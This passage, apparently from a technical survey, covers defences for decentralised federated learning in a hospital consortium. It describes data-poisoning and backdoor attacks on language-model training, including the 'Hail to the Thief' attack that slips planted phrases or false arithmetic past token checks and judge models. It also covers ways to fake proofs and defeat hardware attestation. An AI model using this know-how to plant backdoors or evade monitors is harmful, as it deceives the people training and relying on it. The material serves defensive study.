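3. It builds candidate sentences from the words, guided by the gradient and by how natural each sentence sounds to the model.
4. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and checks whether the average contains it.
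5. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches the remainder again.

In one test, four other participants each contributed 32 short film-review texts. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 texts in the first pass and another 49 in later passes, with no false recoveries. When four participants each contributed only eight e-mail texts of up to 48 tokens, the attack recovered all 32.

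The full attack works only on one family of language models, which includes GPT-J and Pythia, though a weaker version recovers some text from others. Recovery falls towards zero as the average covers more text. With texts of up to 96 tokens, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong. Larger groups and batches offer some protection, but a consortium can't assume that a total is safe just because it combines several members' data. Clipping the gradients made no difference, but adding random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level Shrikanth and colleagues tried.

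### Proving that a hidden update is within limits

Masks hide crafted updates as well as honest ones. If B sends 120 instead of 12, its masked value is 478 instead of 370, and both look random. The total becomes 129 and the average 43. A may notice that the average is too high, but can't tell whether B or C caused it.

Pasquini and colleagues say that secure aggregation prevents state override by hiding the updates that the attacker has to cancel. But in a full mesh, the attacker needs only the sum of those updates, which it can estimate from the previous round's total. Without a limit on the size of updates, the attack should still work approximately.

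One solution is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) uses such proofs to show that each parameter of a hidden update lies in an allowed range. The node writes each parameter in binary and secret-shares every digit. If the range is 0 to 15, four digits worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, and B's 12 becomes 1100.

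To submit 120, B would have to cheat on a digit, for example by entering 15 for the first one, since 15 × 8 = 120. The nodes that hold the pieces check each digit $b$ by jointly computing

$$b\,(1-b),$$

which is zero only if $b$ is 0 or 1. For 15 it is −210, so they reject the update. To save time, they multiply the results for many digits by random numbers and check that the sum is zero.

A limit on each parameter only loosely limits the update as a whole. If an update can change each of ten million parameters by at most 0.001, its norm can still reach about 3.2. The proof also doesn't show how the node produced its numbers. B could submit 15 in every round when honest training would have given 12, and every proof would be valid.

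### Committees and Giskard

In Franzese and colleagues' design, a randomly chosen committee checks the proofs and combines the updates. The committee is large enough that it almost certainly has an honest majority. Its members use *secure multi-party computation*, which lets them compute jointly on secret pieces and reveal only the result. No member sees an update, and honest members get the correct result even if the others cheat.

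They adapted three robust rules to work this way. The one that needs the least computation uses only the direction in which each parameter should move. With 1,000 nodes, 100,000 parameters and a committee of 46, it took about 46 seconds of processor time per round. A version of clipping took around 30 times as long per round, but needed fewer rounds and reached the highest accuracy. The committee has to grow from 46 to 60 members to tolerate the loss of a tenth of its honest members.

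A single committee has to receive every node's pieces, which becomes a bottleneck in a large network. Giskard, the June 2026 protocol by Touat and colleagues, spreads the work over a tree of small committees. It computes an approximate median of each parameter by repeatedly counting how many nodes are at or below some value. With the values 3, 12 and 6 and an allowed range of 0 to 16, the search goes as follows:

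| Question | Nodes answering yes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| At or below 8? | 2 | Median is at most 8 |
| At or below 4? | 1 | Median is above 4 |
| At or below 6? | 2 | Median is at most 6 |
| At or below 5? | 1 | Median is between 5 and 6 |

Each node secret-shares its answer, and its committee checks that the answer is 0 or 1, so a hostile node can change each count by at most one. The committees pass the counts up the tree, and the top committee adds random noise before revealing the total. If B lies in the example, the result still falls between A's 3 and C's 6, to within the precision of the search.

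Giskard requires that the attacker control fewer than a quarter of the nodes, chosen in advance, and that messages arrive within a known time. Its main drawback is the amount of traffic it generates. To find the median of just one parameter, the busiest node could have to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 nodes, a tenth of them hostile, and 1.99 terabytes with a million nodes. This is far less than a single committee would need at that scale, but the traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training even a small neural network this way is unrealistic at present. Touat and colleagues ran their accuracy tests on unencrypted updates.

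The median also performed poorly in those tests when data were very uneven. With 100 nodes, 25 of them hostile, its accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 18% in the worst case, compared with 97% for a more complex robust rule that is impractical to run on hidden updates. The attackers in this test could see every honest update, which Giskard would prevent.

| Method | Hostile nodes allowed | Limit on a crafted update | Reported scale or cost |
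|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing (Ghavamipour and colleagues) | A minority, all following the protocol | None | Up to 1,000 nodes and a million parameters |
| Committee with proofs (Franzese and colleagues) | A minority of the committee, cheating in any way | Range or form of each update | 46 seconds of processor time for 100,000 parameters, with the cheapest rule |
| Giskard (Touat and colleagues) | Fewer than a quarter, fixed in advance | One vote per count | 392 GB at the busiest of 1,000 nodes, for one parameter |

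### Differential privacy

None of these methods hides the final model, which can itself reveal training data. *Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn from a result by adding random noise to it. A procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every set of results $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, or in a stricter version, in one participant's entire data. A small $\varepsilon$ means that the result would be almost as likely without that record or participant. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the probabilities can differ by a factor of 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ by a factor of 22,000.

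Every round that uses the same data weakens the guarantee. In the accounting method that Touat and colleagues use, each round has a privacy cost $\rho$, the costs add up, and

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

If each round satisfies zero-concentrated differential privacy with $\rho = 0.01$, then at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the total $\varepsilon$ is about 0.7 after one round and 7.8 after 100. A designer therefore has to choose the noise level for the whole training run.

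The amount of noise in the model depends on whether the nodes must protect each update or only the total. In *local* differential privacy, each node protects its own update before sending it. If 12 hospitals each add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, their average contains noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or $0.29\sigma$. In *distributed* differential privacy, secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so only the total needs noise of $\sigma$, and the average contains $\sigma/12$, or $0.08\sigma$. Two insiders could leave out their share of the noise or subtract it afterwards, so each hospital should add $\sigma/\sqrt{10}$, which gives the total enough noise from the ten honest hospitals alone.

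This difference can have a large effect on accuracy. Touat and colleagues simulated 11,850 nodes, 24% of them hostile, learning to recognise handwritten characters. Under an attack that reversed the direction of updates, Giskard's method reached about 91% accuracy. With local noise and a robust rule, accuracy was about 56 percentage points lower at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 3 points lower at $\varepsilon = 100$, where the formal privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

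Noise also makes hostile updates harder to recognise. In the earlier example of an insider that shifts its value by 0.5 every round, the total shift stood out after 100 rounds. If every node adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, the spread of honest values grows from 1 to about 3.2, and the shift takes 1,000 rounds to stand out as much.

Palanciyan (2025) simulated fully decentralised networks in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning* and found that privacy methods that added noise or masked updates tended to cause more false alarms and more missed attackers. Noise can also cause clipping to remove most of an honest update. For example, in a model with ten million parameters, noise of 0.001 per parameter has a norm of about 3.2, far above a clipping threshold of 0.5, and clipping shrinks the honest update along with the noise.

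### A choice for the 12 hospitals

The hospitals could use CS₊, the clipping rule suggested earlier, on hidden updates only if they computed all the distances between models by secure multi-party computation. A simpler option is for all 12 to act as one committee, check that each parameter's change since the last shared model is within a fixed range, and release one noisy total. They would replace the comparison of hashes with *verifiable* secret sharing, which lets the committee check that a sender's pieces all belong to the same number.

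For a model with ten million parameters, sharing each bit of every 32-bit number as a separate four-byte piece would take about 170 gigabytes of network traffic per round, compared with 5.3 gigabytes for sending the numbers directly. Franzese and colleagues' timings for clipping grew in proportion to the numbers of nodes and parameters, which suggests very roughly half an hour of computing per round. The traffic and computing time are both feasible if the hospitals exchange updates once a day, but not if they do so every few minutes.

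The fixed range protects less well against slow, persistent pushes than CS₊ does. The hospitals should probably accept this, because nobody can undo a leak of patient data, whereas each hospital can test the averaged model on its own patients before using it. If the training data were public, there would be little to hide, and readable updates with CS₊ would be the better choice.

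## Checking that a participant did the work it claims

A range proof shows that a hidden update is within limits, but not how B produced it. To find out more, other nodes could repeat B's training, measure whether its update improves the model, or use B's processor to verify which program B is running.

### Repeating a sample of the work

To recompute an update, a *validator* starts from the same parameters as B, draws the same examples in the same order and runs the same program. If the validator gets 12 and B submitted 15, B did something else. B must commit to its training data and random choices by signing a hash of them before it learns whether anyone will check them. Otherwise it could search afterwards for a set of examples that happens to produce 15.

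Checking every update would double the computing that the network needs, so a cheaper plan is to check a random sample. If a validator checks each update with probability $p$, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ crafted updates is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Crafted updates | Caught if validators check 5% | Caught if validators check 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 95% |
| 50 | 92% | 99.9% |

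Sampling works well against a free-rider, who has to cheat for many rounds to save much computing, but poorly against the state-override attack, which needs only one update to replace every neighbour's model. If 5% of updates are checked, that update has a 95% chance of going unchecked. In a network that takes deposits, checking 5% of updates makes cheating unprofitable only if the deposit is more than 19 times what an unchecked crafted update earns, and even then an attacker who wants a backdoor may be willing to lose the deposit.

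The hospitals want to find anyone who skips training within 20 rounds. They would have a 95% chance of doing so if they checked 14% of updates, or between one and two hospitals a round. But the validator needs the patient records to check an update. An auditor could rerun the training on each hospital's own premises. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation would make even that unnecessary, but *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they prove. Proving one training step of a network with 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes, so a node that takes 1,000 steps between exchanges would need more than ten days to prove one update.

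Even if validators checked everything, correct computation on poisoned data would pass. If a validator reran the training of Syros and colleagues' attacker, including the eight or so altered pictures, it would get the same update and approve it. A training run on public data can prevent this by specifying which examples each node must use. The hospitals can't do the same, because only the hospital that holds a record can tell whether it is genuine.

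### Small differences between honest machines

Two honest machines can run the same program on the same data and still get slightly different parameters. Floating-point numbers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. With 32-bit numbers,

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216, \qquad 16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218.$$

In the first sum, rounding discards each 1 as it is added. Processors split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and different processors may combine the parts in different orders. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, including software versions and the way a machine divides a model among several GPUs, and notes that small differences can grow over a long series of calculations.

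A validator therefore has to accept any update within some tolerance of its own result, and an attacker can use all of that tolerance in the same direction every round. With a tolerance of 0.01, the two hostile hospitals can shift the average by 0.01/6 per round, so they need about 6,000 rounds to move the model a distance of 10. Clipping at 0.5 allowed the same attack in 120 rounds, so recomputation slows it by a factor of about 50. But the tolerance has to cover the differences that build up between exchanges. If honest machines end up 0.5 apart after a long stretch of local training, recomputation restricts a patient attacker no more than clipping did.

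### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning reduces the amount of training a verifier must recompute. The trainer saves checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters) as it goes, and the verifier reruns only some of the segments between them. Arun and colleagues explain that the verifier chooses the segments in which the parameters changed most, on the assumption that honest training moves in small steps.

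*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which introduced the method, considered four ways to fake a proof:

- recreating the original trainer's proof exactly
- producing a different but valid proof for the same model
- producing an invalid proof that passes verification anyway
- producing a valid proof for a modified version of the model.

Proof-of-learning was meant to be secure because faking a proof would take as much computation as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes ways to fake a proof that take less computation than honest training and a fraction of what earlier attacks needed. These attacks work under different verification settings. The paper concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning optimises models.

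This dispute about computing effort leaves out the insider who is willing to do all the computing in order to plant a backdoor. Such an insider could also spread the change over many small steps to keep it out of the segments that the verifier reruns.

### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

*Verde*, from the decentralised machine-learning company Gensyn, has at least two trainers do the same job. A referee steps in only if their results differ, and needs very little computing power to decide which trainer is right.

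1. Each trainer records a hash of its state every 400 steps. If the final hashes match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, the referee finds the first interval in which the two records diverge. Both trainers rerun those 400 steps and record a hash every 20 steps.
3. They rerun the 20 steps where the new records diverge, hashing each one. This isolates a single training step.
4. They rerun that step and hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in it, such as each matrix multiplication. The referee looks for the first operation to which both gave the same inputs but different outputs.
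5. The referee carries out that one operation and sees whose output is correct.

The trainers have now repeated 421 steps, or about 5% of the job. The referee's single operation needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A trainer can't change its account of the work partway through, because the hash of each training step is computed from the hashes of the operations in that step.

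An honest trainer always wins such a dispute, so the result is correct if at least one trainer is honest. If both trainers collude, they report the same wrong result and no dispute arises. In a large network where a fifth of the nodes collude, two trainers picked at random will both be colluding nodes 4% of the time.

Comparing hashes allows no tolerance, since a difference of one bit changes the whole hash. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes every processor add numbers in the same order. This removes the leeway that an attacker could use. With RepOps, a language model with a billion parameters took about 60% longer to train or run on one type of GPU. Including the duplicated work, they estimate that the whole method takes less than ten times the computation of running the program once. That is far less than a cryptographic proof needs, but still a lot for a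 large training run.

In *Verde*, the client specifies the data and the training settings, and every trainer needs a copy of both. The method therefore suits training on public data but not on patient records.

### Scoring an update by its effect

A validator can also skip the question of how B produced its update and test whether the update helps. Gauntlet, a system from the open training project Templar, does this with data that it chooses at random. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, define the score of an update $\Delta$ as

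$$L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta,\ D),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the current model, $D$ the test data and $\beta$ a small step size. Suppose the model's loss on the test data is 2.500. If an honest update lowers it to 2.480, it scores 0.020. An update that raises the loss to 2.530 scores −0.030.

The scores vary a lot from round to round, so Gauntlet uses them only to rank peers. In a run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds, the validators compared five peers per round and updated each one's long-term rating. The 15 best peers then got equal weight in the average, and the others got none.

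All participants can read one another's updates, so a peer could copy a good one and submit it as its own. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own training data for the round. An update should improve the model more on the data the peer trained on than on other data. A peer that did its assigned work might score 0.024 on its own data and 0.020 on random data, whereas a copied update is equally likely to score higher on either. The validator records +1 for each round in which the update scores higher on the assigned data and −1 for each round in which it scores lower, and keeps a running average. It multiplies the peer's rating by this average, which stays close to zero for a copier.

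Checks that need less computation cover more of the peers. They test for late or missing updates and wrong formats, and compare a few of each peer's parameters with the validator's. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five failures in a row would leave 24% of it.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring, and that a single extreme update could do damage before the peer's rating falls. They address extreme updates by scaling every update to the same norm. Malicious behaviour that escapes the scoring is harder to deal with. A backdoored update might lower the loss on ordinary text to 2.482 and score 0.018, almost as much as an honest update, because random test data are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

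The reliability of held-out scoring also depends on who does it. Gauntlet's validator can draw test examples from the whole training set, but a hospital has only its own patients' data, and Raynal and Troncoso's experiment suggests it would miss many harmful updates. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the largest deposit also chose the list of top peers, so a hostile validator in that position could do more harm than any single peer.

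### What remote attestation proves

*Remote attestation* is a signed statement from a processor about which program it is running in protected memory. For a training node, it would work like this:

1. The processor loads the training program into memory that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read, and computes a hash of it.
2. A secure part of the processor signs the hash with a key that derives from a secret in the chip.
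3. The node's neighbours check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the hash with that of the approved program.
4. The program creates its own signing key inside the protected memory and includes the public half in the statement. Neighbours accept only updates that carry this key's signature.

The hospital's administrator can then no longer replace 12 with 120, because the program signs the number before it leaves protected memory. The administrator can't read the neighbours' updates either, because only the program decrypts them. Attestation is the only check here that also restricts a passive insider. It needs no access to patient data, and a hospital that skipped training would have nothing valid to send.

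Most training happens on GPUs, so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA does this. The GPU starts in a protected mode and produces its own attestation report, and the system encrypts its connection to the processor. The model's parameters then remain protected in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs.

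*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of attestation technology, points out that attestation identifies the loaded code without showing that the code is correct. If the training program has a flaw that lets a neighbour's update take control of it, the program will still pass attestation. The program also trains on whatever data it receives, so a clerk's false records enter the model with a valid signature.

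The primer also assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine will not tamper with the hardware. This is reasonable in a commercial data centre, where the host is a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but in peer-to-peer training the host is the participant, who may be the attacker.

### Attacks on attested hardware

Physical attacks on these processors were once considered expensive. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the equipment. They built their own equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

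Chuang and colleagues' device is an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. The data are encrypted, but current server processors always turn the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary. If the attacker knows that the processor writes one of 16 values to an address, they can record the ciphertext for each and later recognise which one the processor reads. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover an Intel machine's attestation key while Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign statements for programs that ran without protection. They also presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

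| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Reads protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | An interposer | Extracts Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access | Under $1,000 | Extracts Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from programs on AMD's newest servers |
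| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | Forges attestation for an older AMD generation |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that the attack leaves no trace and that the weakness lies in the hardware design. The manufacturers regard such attacks as outside the protection they promise, although Intel (2025) notes that a memory-integrity mode on its newer server processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Research systems often exclude such attacks too. *PAL\*M* (2026), which uses Intel and NVIDIA hardware to attest properties of large generative models, places memory interposers out of scope.

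The BadFuse attack needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used it against AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the current form of attestation. These chips derive a signing key for each firmware version by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. Someone who steals one version's key can therefore derive the keys for older versions but not newer ones. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor through a flaw in old firmware, then exploited missing write protection to extract the seed. An attacker with the seed can derive the key for every version, so updating the firmware doesn't help. Malware with full control of a hospital's server could carry out the attack remotely.

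Until new hardware arrives, the most practical defence is to check who guards the machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A neighbour then checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation. The check took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel processors. An attacker who steals the attestation key from a machine at home can't pass that machine off as one in the organisation's data centre, because the key belongs to a different identifier.

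This doesn't help if the organisation itself is hostile, because a dishonest hospital could certify its own server and then attach an interposer to it. If the consortium wants to rely on attestation, the hospitals should place their training machines with a provider that none of them controls, and refuse processors of the Milan generation. They would then have to trust the provider to guard the hardware, but the provider wouldn't need to see any patient records. If the hospitals keep the machines on their own premises, attestation still hinders malware and thieves, but an insider who can open the machine can defeat it.

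### Language-model training over the internet

Participants in a large language-model run may exchange three kinds of message, and each allows different checks.

| Message | What others can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients or changes in parameters | Size, distance from other updates, effect on held-out data | Ordinary test data don't trigger a backdoor |
| Activations, which one part of the model passes to the next | Whether a second node with the same part gets the same result | The next node doesn't hold the part that produced them |
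| Generated text | Whether the model could have written it, and whether it is correct | Plausible text can still be harmful |

Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, the 40-billion-parameter model trained on Nous Research's Psyche network, both used messages of the first kind. Both also limited participation to an approved list, as Lidin and colleagues note in *Covenant-72B*. Psyche encrypts its links with iroh, but this encryption protects the updates only from outsiders.

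Anyone who registers on a blockchain can join Templar's training runs, and every participant can read all the updates. This reveals little of value when the training data is public.

*Covenant-72B*, the 2026 successor to the 1.2-billion-parameter run, kept Gauntlet and tightened it. A peer now gets a negative score if its update improves the model more on random data than on its assigned data, and the system scales updates relative to their median norm. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. On average, 24 submitted an update each round and Gauntlet selected 17. The finished model answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of similar size. This is good evidence that a network of strangers can train a useful model, but an ordinary benchmark would not reveal whether any of them had planted a backdoor.

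Networks that exchange text use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run in which some workers download the current model and generate answers, validators check that these workers used the right model, and a separate group trains on the approved answers and sends out the new parameters. A worker that only generates answers never submits a gradient, so it can influence the model only through its text.

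The validators use TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues developed. For every 32 tokens it generates, a worker records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer, compressed to 258 bytes. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the text, and compares the activations with the worker's record. Ong and colleagues chose the largest activations because rounding errors mostly affect small ones.

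The comparison still needs a tolerance. In the number format used for most of the TOPLOC tests, up to 38 of the 128 values may differ in scale (their exponent). Among the rest, the leading digits (stored as a number from 0 to 127) may differ by a mean of up to 10 and a median of up to 8. With these limits, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in the tests and raised no false alarms. These are changes a worker might make to save money. An attacker who knows the limits could look for a modified model that stays within them.

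A worker could also write the text by hand and then run it through the correct model. The activations would be genuine because the model did process the text, even though it didn't generate it. The network therefore needs to check whether the model could have produced the text, particularly if other nodes will learn from it.

### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested what happens when one node shares answers that it has tampered with. The nodes used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question, they collect a group of answers and give each a reward $r_i$, which is 1 if the final answer and the format are right and 0 otherwise. They then compute each answer's *advantage*,

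$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a group of four answers with two correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training makes every word of an answer more or less likely according to this single number. If a correct answer also contains the phrase "All hail to the thief", training reinforces the phrase along with the arithmetic.

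The attacker therefore keeps the final answer right and changes something else. Gensyn's blog post about the research, *Hail to the Thief*, gives the example of a solution that adds 2 and 2 to get 5 but still ends with the expected answer.

In the main tests, four nodes trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, and one of the four was malicious. The results are averages over five runs of 100 iterations. Blagoev and colleagues also tried two defences. In the first, a token check, each node uses its own copy of the model to check whether every token is among the 50 most likely at that point. In the second, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters checks each answer, and answers it flags as malicious earn no reward.

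| What the attacker teaches | Result at honest nodes without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations | Stops it | Stops it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Fails | Attack works until iteration 50, then fades |
| To import the attacker's code library | Over 50% success | Stops it | Stops it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubles | Fails | Fails |

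The token check misses the false sum because a small model could plausibly write "5" there by itself. It also requires all nodes to have the same model. The judge avoids that requirement, but it rejected about a quarter of honest, high-quality solutions. Its success also depended heavily on the prompt and the choice of model. When Blagoev and colleagues asked for a verdict without reasoning, the judge accepted 86% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase, and a larger judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% even with reasoning. The result for code is uncertain, because Gensyn's post reports that the judge did not work on programming tasks.

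The attackers did not try to evade either defence. A real attacker could add text to its answers that makes the judge approve them. Hiding the correct answers from the nodes wouldn't help much, because the attack worked equally well when the malicious node guessed them by generating several solutions and taking the most common result.

The success of these attacks also depends on how the nodes divide the questions. When every node supplied some of the answers to every question, the attack on the irrelevant phrase failed if the proportion of malicious nodes was very low. When each node picked its own questions and supplied all the answers to them, the attacker controlled whole groups of answers, and the false-sum attack remained almost as effective with a smaller proportion of malicious nodes. A network that expects few attackers should therefore have several nodes answer each question.

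Blagoev and colleagues suggest combining identical models with exactly reproducible arithmetic, as in RepOps, and a public random seed for each answer. A validator could then regenerate the text and reject it if any token differed. The network should assign the seeds, because a node that chose its own could still pass this check while carrying out the attack on length, in which the malicious node generated 80 answers per question and submitted the longest correct one.

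## Testing a design and responding to a suspected insider

The hospitals' threat-model sheet ends with pass marks, but whether a design appears to meet them depends heavily on the test. Published tests are often weaker than a real attack would be.

### A test plan

1. Fix the threat model and pass marks before running anything, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.
2. Train without an attacker several times. Record each node's accuracy, and how often the clean model gives the attacker's chosen answer to triggered inputs.
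3. Put the attackers where they do the most harm.
4. Let them know the defence, including its thresholds.
5. Repeat the attacks on every graph the network might use, with more and less even data.
6. Report the worst-affected honest node as well as the average, and backdoor success as well as accuracy, over the whole run.

The 12 hospitals should compare each attacked run with a run of the ten honest hospitals alone, as well as with the clean run in step 2. When two hospitals turn hostile, the others also lose those hospitals' honest data, which no defence can replace. Without the second comparison, they might mistake this loss for a failure of the defence and reject one that works. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the loss in groups of four to six hospitals that trained with a central server. In one dataset of skin images, a single centre held 53% of the training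 images. When that centre attacked, four robust rules lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points because its data were missing, but only 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack itself.

Step 3 matters most in sparse graphs. In seven earlier studies that Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed, researchers mostly placed attackers at random or by hand. This can hide a serious weakness. In the BALANCE test, better-placed attackers raised a backdoor's success rate to almost 100%. BALANCE sometimes did worse than plain averaging, perhaps because it rejected honest neighbours while the backdoored models stayed within its limit. In a 300-round test, well-placed attackers who only wanted to lower accuracy did steadily more damage, while attackers in their original positions did little.

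Gabrielli and Tolomei used loose settings for BALANCE, though. At the start of the run, each node accepted any model whose distance from its own was within 1.5 times the size of its own model, compared with 0.3 times by default. Each node also gave its neighbours' models three-quarters of the weight instead of half. The results are therefore better evidence that placement matters than that BALANCE is weak.

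All positions in the hospitals' full mesh are equivalent, but the hospitals' data differ. Malkani tested every hospital and every pair of hospitals as attackers instead of a sample. Twelve hospitals form 66 pairs, a manageable number of runs for a small model.

Many published evaluations skip steps 4 to 6. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for training with a server. About 40% used simple attacks such as random noise or swapped labels, about half gave all participants similar data, and only 4% reported results for individual participants. The choice of task can also make a defence look stronger than it is. When a fifth of the participants were hostile, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits but about 50% on CIFAR-10's photographs.

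Khan and colleagues also designed an attack on FLDetector, which predicts each participant's next update from its earlier ones and flags large differences. Their attack keeps crafted updates close to the prediction, and FLDetector missed every attacker when they tested it on a dataset of handwritten characters. The equivalent test for the hospitals' design simulates an insider that changes every parameter by the maximum the range check allows, in the same direction every round.

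An average result across hospitals can hide damage to one of them. In Malkani's tests on heart-disease records, one attack used values within the normal spread of honest ones. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under median aggregation but almost nothing under plain averaging.

Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that many attacks need several hostile participants in every round. If a server picks ten of 100 participants at random, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least four are picked. Under more realistic conditions, several attacks lost their effect or visibly harmed ordinary accuracy. This argument is weaker for peer-to-peer training over fixed links, because a hostile neighbour takes part in every round.

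### BackDFL's comparison of defences

In BackDFL (August 2026), Bouchiha and colleagues tested 13 defences under the same conditions. Five were rules for peer-to-peer training. The other eight were designed for training with a server, and each node applied them to its neighbours' updates. The benchmark includes six backdoor attacks, six graphs and seven datasets, from handwritten digits to phone sensor readings. The default network has 20 nodes with ten neighbours each. Hostile nodes make up 15% of the network and poison a quarter of their data.

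The main comparison used three attacks. Neurotoxin has a fixed trigger and changes parameters that honest training tends not to change. A3FL and IBA also optimise the trigger, which makes them harder to filter out. IBA was the strongest. At the worst-affected honest node, it succeeded at least half the time in about three-quarters of the combinations of defence and data. A3FL reached that level in 35% of the combinations and Neurotoxin in 21%. The table gives IBA's success rate at the worst-affected honest node under seven of the defences.

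| Defence | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data | Traffic signs, even data | Traffic signs, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABALANCE | 90.4% | 91.2% | 8.2% | 37.0% |
| FLAME | 87.4% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| UBAR | 72.3% | 80.7% | 4.6% | 40.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| BALANCE | 72.7% | 85.7% | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.0% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
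| Self-centred clipping | 80.9% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 86.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the IBA backdoor attack succeeded at least 68% of the time against all 13 defences. On traffic signs, six defences kept its success rate to 10% or less when data was evenly distributed, but only three kept it below 50% when data was uneven. Multi-Krum, which averages the updates closest to their neighbours, went from one of the best defences to one of the worst. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell only from 94.0% to 92.2%, so a test without a backdoor would hardly have shown the difference.

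ABALANCE and FLAME were the most consistent defences, with attack success rates averaging about 35% over the three attacks. ABALANCE is Bouchiha and colleagues' version of BALANCE and sets its limit from the distances each node observes. FLAME removes outlying updates, clips the rest and adds noise. Self-centred clipping had the worst average, at 68.5%.

The attack's success also depended heavily on the graph. Without a defence, Neurotoxin's peak success on phone-sensor data ranged from 65% on a regular graph of 50 nodes to 98% on a ring. Only ABALANCE and UBAR removed the backdoor on all six graphs, within six rounds of the attack's end. This test used one of the easiest tasks and the weakest of the three main attacks. On uneven traffic-sign data, the least accurate node reached only 80–83% accuracy under UBAR, compared with about 93% under ABALANCE.

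Even these results may be optimistic, because the attackers did not know the graph and could not choose the most damaging positions. IBA and A3FL also predate ABALANCE, so nobody designed them to get past it. BackDFL does not test CS₊, the clipping rule with the strongest guarantee for a full mesh, so anyone who uses it needs to test it against these attacks.

### Warning signs in a running system

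| Sign | Attack it may reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An update of unusual size or direction | Crafted update | Rare patients, a new scanner or very little data |
| Two signed hashes from one node for the same round | Equivocation or a stolen key | A restart after a crash |
| Models that drift apart late in training | An attempt to isolate a node or split the network | Broken links, or a change in one node's data |
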